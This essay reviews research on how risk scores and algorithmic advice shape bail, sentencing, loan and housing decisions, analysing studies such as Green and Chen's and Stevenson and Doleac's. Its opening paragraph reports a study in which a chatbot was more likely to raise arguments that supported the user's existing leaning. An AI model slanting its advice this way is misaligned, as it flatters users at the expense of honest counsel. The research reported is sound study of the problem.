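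Recent experiments with language models mostly study conversations, which give people far more than a score does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, including sharing money with a stranger and investing. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, rather than pushing everyone towards efficiency. Results for moral tasks did not differ significantly from the rest.

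Advice may also affect answers to hypothetical trolley problems more than it affects real sacrifices. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT, to another person or to nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave. A judge's decisions also have real consequences, although she doesn't bear them herself.

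Two experiments on financial advice come close to separating the effect of a number from the effect of its source, but neither asked anyone to judge another person's case. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave people a model's numerical recommendation for a pension portfolio, with or without an explanation in words, but no group received the figures from a human. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varied the style of the advice and the label saying who wrote it. It measured ratings rather than decisions, and people rated AI-written advice about half a standard deviation better suited to the situation when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label.

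No published experiment seems to vary both the format of a risk estimate (number or word) and its source (human or machine) for people deciding cases. Such an experiment would need four versions of the same bail file, with the risk given as "27%" or "moderate" and attributed to a model or a pretrial officer. Every judge would get a key defining "moderate" as 27%. Before deciding, each judge would estimate the risk herself and say whether the law allowed detention. If the machine source prompts judges to think about efficiency, those who read "moderate" from a model should check the legal ground for detention less often than those who read it from an officer. If judges give extra weight to numbers (quantification fixation), the officer's 27% should affect decisions as much as the model's.

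## Experiments that show risk scores to people deciding cases

In most experiments on risk assessments, some participants decide a case with an assessment and others decide the same case without one. The first group's task resembles a judge's much more than choosing hotels or answering trolley problems does, because they receive a forecast about a particular person and decide what happens to him.

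### Two jewel thieves

In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Starr (2014) asked 83 criminal law students to sentence two men who had each stolen $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert was a middle-aged, married executive at a chain of jewellery stores. He was worried about the cost of his daughters' college education, so he stole jewels from the stores and left fakes in their place. William was an unemployed 21-year-old alcoholic who had dropped out of high school. He saw an open display case at a mall and grabbed what he could. Both had the same minor criminal record, and students could give each man up to 20 years in prison.

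About half the students also learned how a fictional tool had rated the two men: "low risk" for Robert and "moderate-to-high risk" for William. Of the 43 students without the ratings, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence, 13 gave it to William and 13 treated them equally. Of the 40 with the ratings, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence and 23 gave it to William. The ratings raised William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months, a third of the average sentence. Because the ratings were words rather than numbers, the experiment tests the effect of having a risk assessment, not of seeing a percentage.

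People who care mainly about what offenders deserve have a reason to punish Robert more, because he planned his deception, while those who care mainly about future crime would find William's circumstances more worrying. Starr therefore concludes that the ratings led at least some students to give more weight to preventing crime relative to the other aims of punishment. But although all the students knew William's age and history, some may not have realised how strongly such facts predict reoffending. They could have learned from the rating that William was more dangerous than they had thought, without any change in how much they cared about danger.

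### Poverty as an excuse and as a warning

*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports a larger experiment, with 340 judges who had sentencing experience. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half the versions included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. The table gives the chance that a judge would choose jail or prison, from Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

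| Version of the file | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Risk assessment included | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were more lenient towards the poor man than the other man when they didn't see the assessment, but harsher towards him when they did. The average incarceration rate for the two men hardly changed (52.7% without the assessment and 52.8% with it), so a court that tracked only its overall rate would have missed the effect.

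Skeem and colleagues think that judges who were considering blame treated poverty as a partial excuse, and that the assessment led them to treat it as a sign of future crime instead. If so, the assessment changed how poverty bore on the decision, which is a change in moral frame. But they suggest that stereotypes may also have led judges to read the same score as a higher risk when the defendant was poor, which would be a change in beliefs.

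The decisions alone can't settle whether scores change moral reasoning. Suppose a judge rates each of two men from 0 to 10 on blame and on risk, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results, and treats the man with the higher total more harshly.

| What the assessment changes | Weights (blame, risk) | Poor man (blame, risk) | Affluent man (blame, risk) | Poor man's total | Affluent man's total |
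|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no assessment) | 0.6, 0.4 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Weights only | 0.4, 0.6 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Beliefs only | 0.6, 0.4 | 4, 7 | 6, 3 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Green and Chen object that both experiments measured only decisions. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether the assessment made people care more about risk or just changed their estimate of it, since either could produce the same decisions.

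The judges' results may also overstate what happens in court. Skeem and colleagues deliberately chose a case where either probation or incarceration would have been reasonable, and a real judge has a fuller file and meets the defendant.

### One group to predict and another to decide

Green and Chen asked some people to estimate risk and others to make the decisions. Asking the decision-makers for estimates would have made them think about risk even when they had no score, and that could have hidden the effect the researchers were looking for.

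The 2,140 participants were American online workers. About half decided whether to detain or release defendants awaiting trial. The others decided on applications for government home improvement loans, where the risk of default competes with the aim of helping people on low incomes. The instructions explained these competing considerations and did not tell anyone to focus on risk. In each setting, participants read short profiles drawn from the same 300 real people.

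The researchers trained a model for each setting on more than 40,000 past cases. Each model was about as accurate as the tools in use. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw the model's predictions as percentages in steps of 10, with no recommendation. A quarter of all participants estimated the risk for 40 people each, and the rest made decisions about 30 people each.

Green and Chen then gave each decision a "perceived risk", the average estimate from predictors who had seen the same profile in the same format. For example, if predictors' estimates for a defendant averaged 50% without the score and 40% with it, the analysis would assume that deciders believed the risk was 40% if they had seen the score and 50% if they hadn't. Each average came from about 18 estimates.

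### What each coefficient means

The main analysis was a logistic regression, which models the odds of an event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 75% chance of detention, for instance, is odds of 3. Leaving out some adjustments, such as one for participants who were harsher than others, the equation was:

log odds of detention or rejection = a + (b × R) + (c × S) + (d × R × S)

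R is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, so a perceived risk of 30% means R = 3. S is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for everyone else.

When no score is shown, the coefficient a sets the odds of detention for someone with a perceived risk of zero, and b is the effect of each extra 10 points of perceived risk. When a score is shown, c shifts those odds, and d is the change in the effect of each extra 10 points. If scores only changed beliefs about risk, c and d should both be close to zero, because R already accounts for the new beliefs.

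| Setting | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | −2.74 | 0.60 | −1.14 | 0.27 |
| Loans | −4.15 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

Only the 0.05 in the loan setting was small enough to be explained by chance. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the multiplier of the odds. In the pretrial setting, each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without a score and by 2.39 with one (b + d = 0.87). In the loan setting, a score roughly doubled the odds of rejection for an applicant with no perceived risk (coefficient c), and the increase was similar at higher levels of perceived risk.

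The fitted equations give these chances of a negative decision:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

The pretrial score made detention less likely for defendants with a perceived risk below about 42% and more likely for those above it. The loan score made rejection more likely at every level of perceived risk.

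### Simulating new beliefs with old weights

The scores also changed people's estimates of risk. In the pretrial setting, predictors who saw the score estimated an average risk of 38.9%, compared with 40.6% for those who did not. The detention rate also fell, from 44.5% to 42.1%. In the loan setting, the average risk estimate fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the share of loans rejected went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

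To estimate how much of this came from a change in weights, Green and Chen simulated what people would have done with the new beliefs and the old weights, a combination no group in the experiment had. They fitted models of how participants made predictions and decisions, with and without a score, and applied them to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other loan applicants. They compared a version in which the score changed only the predictions with one in which it also changed how people decided. The difference between the two versions estimates the effect of that second change.

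In the loan simulation, 22.2% of applicants were rejected without a score. The rate fell to 14.9% when the score changed only people's risk estimates, but rose to 23.2% when it also changed how they decided. The change in how people decided therefore added 8.3 points, more than offsetting the 7.3-point drop from the lower estimates.

In the pretrial simulation, the change in how people decided, which included greater sensitivity to risk, reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. This widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Sensitivity to risk may not explain the whole increase, because participants could see each defendant's race, and the models let the score change how people responded to race, age and type of offence as well as to risk.

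### What participants said they valued

After their decisions, participants divided 100 points among the considerations that a judge or loan officer should value. In the pretrial setting, participants who had not seen scores gave freedom an average of 25.8 points, compared with 26.7 from those who had. Incapacitation (preventing crime by locking people up) got 30.9 and 29.9 points, respectively. Both differences could easily be due to chance, as could those in the loan setting. In response to a separate question, participants who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

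If scores did make people give more weight to risk, those people didn't notice, and their stated values moved slightly in the opposite direction. The restaurant experiment on quantification fixation had a similar result.

The participants may instead have been right about themselves, and the regression wrong. Whether the regression was wrong depends on whether other people's average estimates are a good measure of what each decider believed.

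### When people agree more closely about risk

Suppose everyone detains a defendant if they estimate his risk at above 45%. People estimate one defendant's risk at 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 22 points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 75% of people put him above 45% and detain him. Suppose a score then brings people's estimates closer together, reducing the standard deviation to 15 points. The average is still 60%, but about 84% of people now detain him. For a defendant whose average estimate is 30%, the share who detain him falls from about 25% to 16%.

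Detention has become rarer at low risk and more common at high risk, as in the experiment, but nobody's values have changed. In the fitted equations, the real participants were equally likely to detain or release at a perceived risk of about 46% without a score and 45% with one. In the detention rule, this point is the threshold L ÷ H, where L is the weight on liberty and H is the weight on harm. If people follow that rule, the pretrial score barely changed how they weighed liberty against harm.

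Closer agreement could explain the whole increase in steepness if the spread of estimates shrank by about 31%, from 22 points to about 15. It would have to shrink further if people also disagreed for other reasons, such as having different thresholds. Green and Chen report an average spread of about 22 points, but not separate figures for people with and without a score. Seeing a percentage gives everyone the same starting point, so it very likely brought estimates closer together, but it is unclear whether the spread shrank enough to explain the whole increase.

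Closer agreement would also make the averages more reliable. An average of 18 estimates with a spread of 22 points is typically off by about 5 points, and such errors make a relationship look flatter than it is. Smaller errors with the score would therefore make the curve look steeper, even if deciders behaved just as they did without it.

In an appendix, Green and Chen consider a related explanation, that scores made people more confident in their estimates. They acknowledge that greater confidence would produce the pretrial pattern, but reply that it would not produce the loan pattern and that participants with scores did not report being more confident in their decisions. Neither reply rules out closer agreement in the pretrial setting, because people can agree more closely without feeling more confident, and the loan results may have a different cause.

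They also argue that greater confidence would have much the same effect, because risk would still have become a stronger influence on who is detained. That is true for the defendants. But a judge who cares about liberty as much as before, and can now tell more easily who is dangerous, is using the score as its designers intended without changing her moral frame.

### What counts as a 30% risk

In the loan results, people without a score were equally likely to approve or reject an applicant at a perceived risk of about 69%. With a score, that balance point was about 52%. Closer agreement cannot explain this drop. It should have made rejections rarer, because most applicants were well below 69%. The drop looks much more like a real change in the threshold.

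But predictors put the average applicant's risk at 38.5% without scores and 24.3% with them, so an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% looked safer than average to the first group and riskier than average to the second. If a participant simply rejects the riskiest fifth or so of the applicants she sees, scores that lower her estimates of everyone's risk will make her more likely to reject an applicant she puts at 30%, though she cares no more about default than before. Her overall rejection rate will stay the same, which is roughly what happened. According to the fitted equations, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of rejecting the average applicant, with or without a score.

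This would still matter in a real loan office, because officials who always reject the same share of applicants will not approve more loans when told that applicants are safer than they thought. But the cause would be a habit of ranking people rather than a greater fear of default.

Deciders may also have taken less notice of the scores than predictors did. Predictors could earn up to $1 extra for accuracy, which gave them a reason to follow the model, but deciders had no such bonus. If a decider's own estimate fell by only 5 points while the predictors' average fell by 14, the analysis would underestimate the risk she perceived and so count her ordinary caution as a new aversion to risk.

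Green and Chen reply that almost half the applicants whose estimated risk fell were rejected more often when deciders saw the score. Deciders would have had to raise their estimates for those applicants while predictors lowered theirs, which is implausible. But if deciders had ignored the scores completely, about half the applicants would still have been rejected more often by chance. Applicants whose estimated risk fell further did tend to get more favorable decisions, so the scores had some influence. Inattention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it.

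The appendix also covers the possibility that scores made people see less benefit in granting a loan, rather than fear default more. The decisions would look the same either way, just as a judge's decisions show only the ratio of L to H. Both would be changes in weights, so this possibility is less of a threat to the main conclusion.

Researchers could test several of these explanations by asking deciders, after their last decision, to estimate the risk for a few of the people they had just judged. Some would probably adjust their estimates to justify their decisions, but the answers would show whether deciders' beliefs resembled the predictors' averages. The experiment is good evidence that better predictions don't automatically carry over into decisions. The evidence that scores changed people's decision weights is weaker, and it is weakest in the pretrial setting, which most resembles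 a court.

### Who needs housing and who would benefit

Even if participants did give risk more weight, that would not mean they had shifted from protecting rights to pursuing efficiency. In the pretrial setting, they had to balance freedom against risk, but no rule prohibited detaining any defendant, so they had no such rule to overlook. Their increased sensitivity to risk also led them to release more people. A judge who cares about defendants' rights might welcome a colleague's decision to stop jailing low-risk defendants.

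An experimenter could look for a change in moral frame by including some defendants whom a judge cannot legally detain and checking whether participants who saw scores detained them more often, but none of these experiments did this.

An experiment on housing for homeless households comes closer to testing moral reasoning, because participants had to choose between two principles of allocation. *Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022) asked online workers which of two households should get a place in a housing programme. Half read only descriptions of the households, and half also saw an algorithm's predictions. Each choice was classified by whether it favoured the more vulnerable household or the one likely to benefit more from the help. In one part of the study, 179 people had no assigned goal, and about 90% of them consistently favoured one principle, with 94 choosing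 better outcomes and 67 choosing the more vulnerable household.

Kube and colleagues conclude that there are three main types of decision-maker. Some people are committed to helping the most vulnerable, and others to getting the best outcomes. The rest put the vulnerable first until they see predictions of outcomes, then switch to choosing the best outcomes. Their switch is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that an algorithm's output can move people towards efficiency reasoning. It is hard to explain as only a change in beliefs, because they started to rank households by a different principle.

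But the predictions were about outcomes, so they may have led people to think that outcomes were what mattered. A tool that scored vulnerability might have had the opposite effect. The predictions also made it easier for people already committed to a principle, including those who put the vulnerable first, to act on it consistently. Vulnerability is also a kind of need, not an entitlement like Dev's right to return to his flat. Someone who stops putting the neediest household first gives up one idea of fairness but doesn't necessarily break a promise or violate a right.

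### Tests with professionals

Green and Chen ran the same small trial in December 2019 and May 2020 to check whether the pandemic had affected their participants. The average detention rates for the same 100 defendants were almost identical in both trials, with a correlation of 0.97. Their measurements seem stable, at least among online workers. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with judges or loan officers. Records from courts in Kentucky and Virginia cover real decisions, but not what the judges believed about each defendant's risk.

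Other laboratory studies mostly measure predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This result is evidence about beliefs, and it suggests that people often stick to a first impression.

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, collected both estimates and decisions from 309 people working in the juvenile justice system, about four in five of them probation officers. Participants read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. A risk assessment had placed him in one of four categories, from low to very high. Participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime. They then learned that he had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they were to revoke his probation and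 place him in a residential facility, or to recommend doing so.

The average estimate rose from 17% for a "low" risk to 37% for "moderate" and 51% for "high". But some participants thought "low" meant no risk and others thought it meant 50%, while estimates for "high" ranged from 0% to 90%. Participants who gave higher estimates were more likely to favour placement, by about 2 points for every 10 points of estimated risk. The category had no detectable effect of its own once the researchers controlled for these estimates.

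That is what we would expect if a risk category changes people's beliefs about risk but not the weight they give it. But every participant had a category, so the experiment can't show whether having one makes people care more about risk. Participants also had to estimate the risk before deciding, a prompt that Green and Chen deliberately avoided. And few were inclined to revoke probation over a positive marijuana test, since the average participant put the chance of doing so at only 10.5%. With so few people close to changing their decision, even a substantial change in weights might have gone unnoticed.

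Professionals gave widely different estimates for the same category in words, and a percentage would presumably bring them much closer together. This matters for the debate over closer agreement because a court that switched from words to numbers could then treat low-risk and high-risk defendants more differently without any change in its judges' values.

Professionals have reputations to protect, which gives them another reason to follow a score. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models decisions in which a mistake feels worse if it goes against what a risk score implied. Take a judge with an H of 100 and an L of 30, who normally detains anyone whose risk is above 30%. If she releases a man rated high risk, a new crime might feel 50% worse to her, which would raise H to 150 and lower her threshold to 20%. If he is rated low risk, she might feel worse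 about jailing him needlessly, which might raise L to 45 and her threshold to 45%. She would become harsher to people with high scores and more lenient to people with low ones. Her weights would change because she wants to avoid blame or regret, not because public safety or the defendant's liberty has become more important to her. Anonymous online workers have little to fear from blame, so the effect could be stronger among officials.

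A score can also change how hard people work. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial with bank committees that decided on small business loans. Credit scores made the committees more productive and the lending more profitable. But committee members also put in more effort and got more done when they only expected a score to become available. They hadn't yet seen the score, so they could not have learned anything about the applicant from it or been distracted by it from his circumstances. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores gave the members a stronger incentive to use the information they already had.

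Child protection workers may have responded similarly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases or referrals, in which workers deciding whether to investigate could get real-time support from an algorithm. Access to it reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that it also shifted their attention to information the algorithm left out, which would fit the more hopeful prediction about judges. But this information may just have helped them estimate the danger to a child, and the notes, which record only what workers discussed, do not show whether anyone thought more about what the family was owed.

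## What judges did after courts adopted risk scores

Kentucky has used risk assessments in bail decisions since 1976, and Virginia has used one in sentencing since 2002. If scores change judges' moral reasoning as much as some of the experiments suggest, court records should by now show judges treating people with high scores more harshly and giving less weight to facts that affect how much blame someone deserves but not how likely they are to reoffend.

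Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. One analysis they cite, by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower when courts used a tool. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, which isn't trivial, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In the first randomised trial in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases, showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) made no significant difference to how often their decisions turned out to be too lenient or too harsh, given who went on to reoffend.

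Judges in that trial followed the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time. This figure measures agreement rather than influence, because it includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision without the tool. But in the more recent Utah trial, judges moved somewhat towards the tool's advice when they saw it.

Judges often override a tool's recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge in Kentucky overruled the recommended default about two-thirds of the time. This supports Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who see no evidence that judges rely too heavily on the tools. But a judge can reject a tool's advice and still think only about risk. In Kentucky, judges could override a recommendation of release just by saying "flight risk" to a court officer on the phone.

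Researchers often evaluate judges' overrides by whether they predict misconduct better than the algorithm does. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that, by this measure, 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If a judge released a risky defendant because she thought the law gave her no ground to hold him, and he then missed his court date, researchers would count her decision as a mistake. Such studies provide evidence about judges' forecasts, but they can't show whether a judge forecast badly or had an aim other than preventing misconduct.

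### Young defendants in Virginia

Sentencing is a better place to look for a different aim, because courts openly consider both what offenders deserve and what they might do next. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentencing in Virginia. The state lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or a shorter sentence, and built a risk assessment to select them. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper describes the tool in detail.

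The tool covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who would otherwise go to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. A prosecutor or probation officer added up points for factors such as age, sex, employment and criminal record. If the total fell below a cut-off, the officer ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front sheet. To find the score, a judge had to look through the pages behind it, which gave only a point total with no probability attached.

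Defendants just below the cut-off, whom the tool recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation probably caused these differences, because people so close to the cut-off should otherwise be very similar. Still, judges diverted only 44% of those whom the tool recommended for diversion.

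Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having served five or more adult jail or prison terms added only 9. This makes sense as a forecast because young people commit more crime, but courts have traditionally been lenient to the young because they are impulsive and immature. Virginia's judges kept to that tradition, diverting defendants under 23 more often than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, by 6 to 7 percentage points. The gap was similar whether or not the tool recommended diversion, even though judges diverted only 16% of the defendants it did not recommend.

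The tool hurt young defendants somewhat. After Virginia adopted it, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became about 12% longer relative to those of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Young defendants' relative chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points, and their relative sentence length by about 50%. The actual increase in incarceration was therefore only about a quarter of what it would have been if judges had always followed the tool.

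This suggests that culpability, or how much blame a person deserves, still mattered to judges once they could see a risk-based recommendation. Culpability belongs to rights-based reasoning if an offender has a right to a punishment no harsher than he deserves, even if a longer sentence would make the public safer. Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether judges were departing from the tool's recommendations because they had noticed risks it missed. They built their own risk score and found that it did not predict the departures.

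Judges may have been lenient to young defendants because of their shorter records rather than their youth. A 20-year-old who gets 13 points for his age needs 13 fewer points from everything else to match a 40-year-old's total, so he will usually have a shorter record. A judge who considered records but not youth would therefore seem lenient to the young. Because sentencing guidelines also account for criminal history, comparing people with the same guideline sentence reduces this problem, but may not remove it.

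A judge might also be lenient for reasons of efficiency, thinking that a 20-year-old will soon grow out of crime or that prison would do him more lasting damage. And much of the leniency may not have come from judges, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia followed guilty pleas, in which the prosecutor often negotiates the sentence. The published paper says only that the departures are "suggestive of alternative objectives".

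Not all of those objectives deserve protection. Women and unemployed people were also more likely to be diverted than others with the same score, which could be a form of mercy. But the discretion that let judges consider a young man's immaturity also left room for racial bias. Among defendants not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than comparable white ones.

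### A recommendation as cover

After Virginia's courts adopted a separate tool for sex offenders, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Culpability doesn't explain this result. The tool could only make the guidelines harsher, by raising the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores.

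Stevenson and Doleac prefer an explanation for this leniency that several judges gave them. If a judge is lenient and the defendant offends again, she can point to his low score. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whom political attack ads made notorious in the 1980s. Judges may instead have learned that defendants with low scores were less dangerous than they had thought, but Stevenson and Doleac doubt this because the tool only ranked defendants against one another and did not give their probability of reoffending.

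A change in Kentucky's bail law allowed a better test. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, a court officer could tell the judge by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. Officers calculated risk the same way before and after the change.

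In the points table in McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, a single point could separate a moderate-risk defendant from a high-risk one. Someone arrested while another case was pending got 7 points. A misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and the lack of a verified local address added 2 each, for a total of 13, which counted as moderate risk. One old felony conviction would have raised the total to 14, which counted as high risk, so the new recommendation would not have applied.

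Before Kentucky passed a law making risk assessments mandatory, judges released about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, while decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed. The Intercept (2020) describes a 13-point rise in release without bail in the months after assessments became mandatory. Albright attributes most of the increase to the recommendation rather than to the assessments themselves.

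To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between risk scores of 13 and 14. Even before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail for defendants just above the line.

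That estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had already used it by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. Crossing that line affected bail decisions about 80% as much before the law as after it, so judges had probably been using the labels in about 80% of cases. With this adjustment, the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

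The increase also appeared in cases where a risk label could add almost no information. People charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors were obviously low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that when the legislature recommended release, it took some of the blame away from the judge if the defendant then committed a crime. People can see that kind of mistake, but they can't see when a judge has jailed someone who would have behaved well.

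In the detention rule, which compares p × H with L, blame can be part of H, the weight on harm. Suppose a judge's H of 100 consists of 60 for the harm to a victim and 40 for the blame she would suffer herself. With an L of 30, she sets money bail when p is above 30%. If a recommendation of release halves the blame, H falls to 80 and her threshold rises to 37.5%. She now releases a man with a 35% risk whom she would previously have held, although she cares exactly as much about victims and about liberty as she did before. (Albright's own model goes further and assumes that judges worry only about their reputations.)

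An observer who knew what this judge believed about p would see that her decision weights had changed, and might conclude that she had come to respect defendants' liberty more. If the tool had recommended detention, the observer might instead conclude that she had become preoccupied with public safety. Blame is therefore an alternative explanation for almost any shift in judges' decisions after a court adopts a tool, including some that would otherwise look like a change of moral frame.

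Albright's results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Her main analysis tests it against only one alternative, that recommendations work by informing judges about risk. She assumes that judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new from the recommendation. But a judge who didn't know what "moderate" meant might have inferred from the recommendation that the legislature considered such people safe enough to release. Another judge might have followed the recommendation because she thought she should respect the legislature's wishes. If she took the law to mean that low-risk defendants were owed their release, the recommendation would have strengthened her rights-based reasoning. Some judges may also not have bothered to override the recommendation, even though doing so took only a few words.

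Fear of blame should vary with circumstances more than moral convictions do. A second paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Their views about liberty are unlikely to have changed for a few weeks and then changed back. But the recommendation may have mattered less than the election, since a judge who wanted to look tough would have detained more high-risk people even without a recommendation.

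### What judges say about scores

Judges talk openly about blame. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched some of their hearings. One, whom he calls Judge Jones, said her "worst nightmare" was to release someone who then hurt somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day. Judge Hall admitted he sometimes cited a risk score to justify a decision the victim opposed, such as not locking the defendant up.

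After their courts adopted risk scores, all the judges still spoke of a duty to defendants to impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring them back to court safely, alongside their duty to protect the public. It is less clear how much the duty to defendants influenced their decisions. One judge said she used punitive conditions more often than she wanted to because her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go.

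When judges set a score aside, it was often because of the current charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old arrested with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose long record gave him a high score. She thought the score exaggerated the danger and refused to impose the strict conditions that court staff recommended. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. In both cases she trusted her own view of the offence more than the score, and this did not always favour the defendant. The parole agents in Lynch's study also relied on their own judgement without being especially protective of parolees.

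Judges seem to give the charge a lot of weight even without a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Judges in that court were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again. They may have misjudged that risk because a vivid charge distracted them from better predictors, or they may have been punishing people for the alleged offence before any trial.

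Time pressure made the number more attractive. Judge Brown said he normally wanted to know why someone had a high score, but when he had just run into court without having read the file, "you jump to this section where there is a number". Of all the remarks in these interviews, this one comes closest to the effect that the experiments on quantification predict. But it suggests that he relied on the number because it was quick to find, not because he had compared it with the rest of the file and given it extra weight.

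Pennsylvania's judges sound more hostile. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of them about a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020, and almost none used it. About half worried that risk assessments ignored a defendant's humanity. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and another objected to any formula that would stop them from seeing defendants as human beings.

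The tool did not show judges any scores, so this does not show that they were defending individuals against scores. After years of public protest, the state's sentencing commission had reduced the tool to a small text box, which contained "Additional Information" if the defendant was at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" meant that the judge should consider ordering a background report. Judges already had settled habits about when to order one, and many didn't know where to find the box. One refused to believe that the tool was in use and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

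The judges' most common reason for ignoring the tool was that it wasn't useful to them. Concerns about humanity usually came up later, when Pruss asked. Most judges also said they gave little weight to overall statistics on reoffending. They were more interested in whether this defendant had a job, used drugs or was becoming more violent. Those facts are about an individual, but they are also the sort that predict crime, so a judge can insist on treating each person individually and still be asking only how dangerous the defendant is.

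Judges may also describe their own reasoning inaccurately. Seven of the 15 judges told Pruss that they sentenced better than other judges. Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, but did not think this applied to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail, but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In a national survey that Esthappan describes, 79% of judges said that their decisions always or often agreed with the tool's recommendations. The records from Virginia and Kentucky show much lower agreement, although they come from different courts than the survey.

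### What an average can hide

In Virginia, the average sentence for nonviolent offenders did not change after courts adopted the tool. But sentences became about 10% longer for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and about 7% shorter for the fifth with the lowest. Risk had come to matter more in sentencing, but the average did not show it because the two changes cancelled out, as they did in the experiment by Skeem and colleagues.

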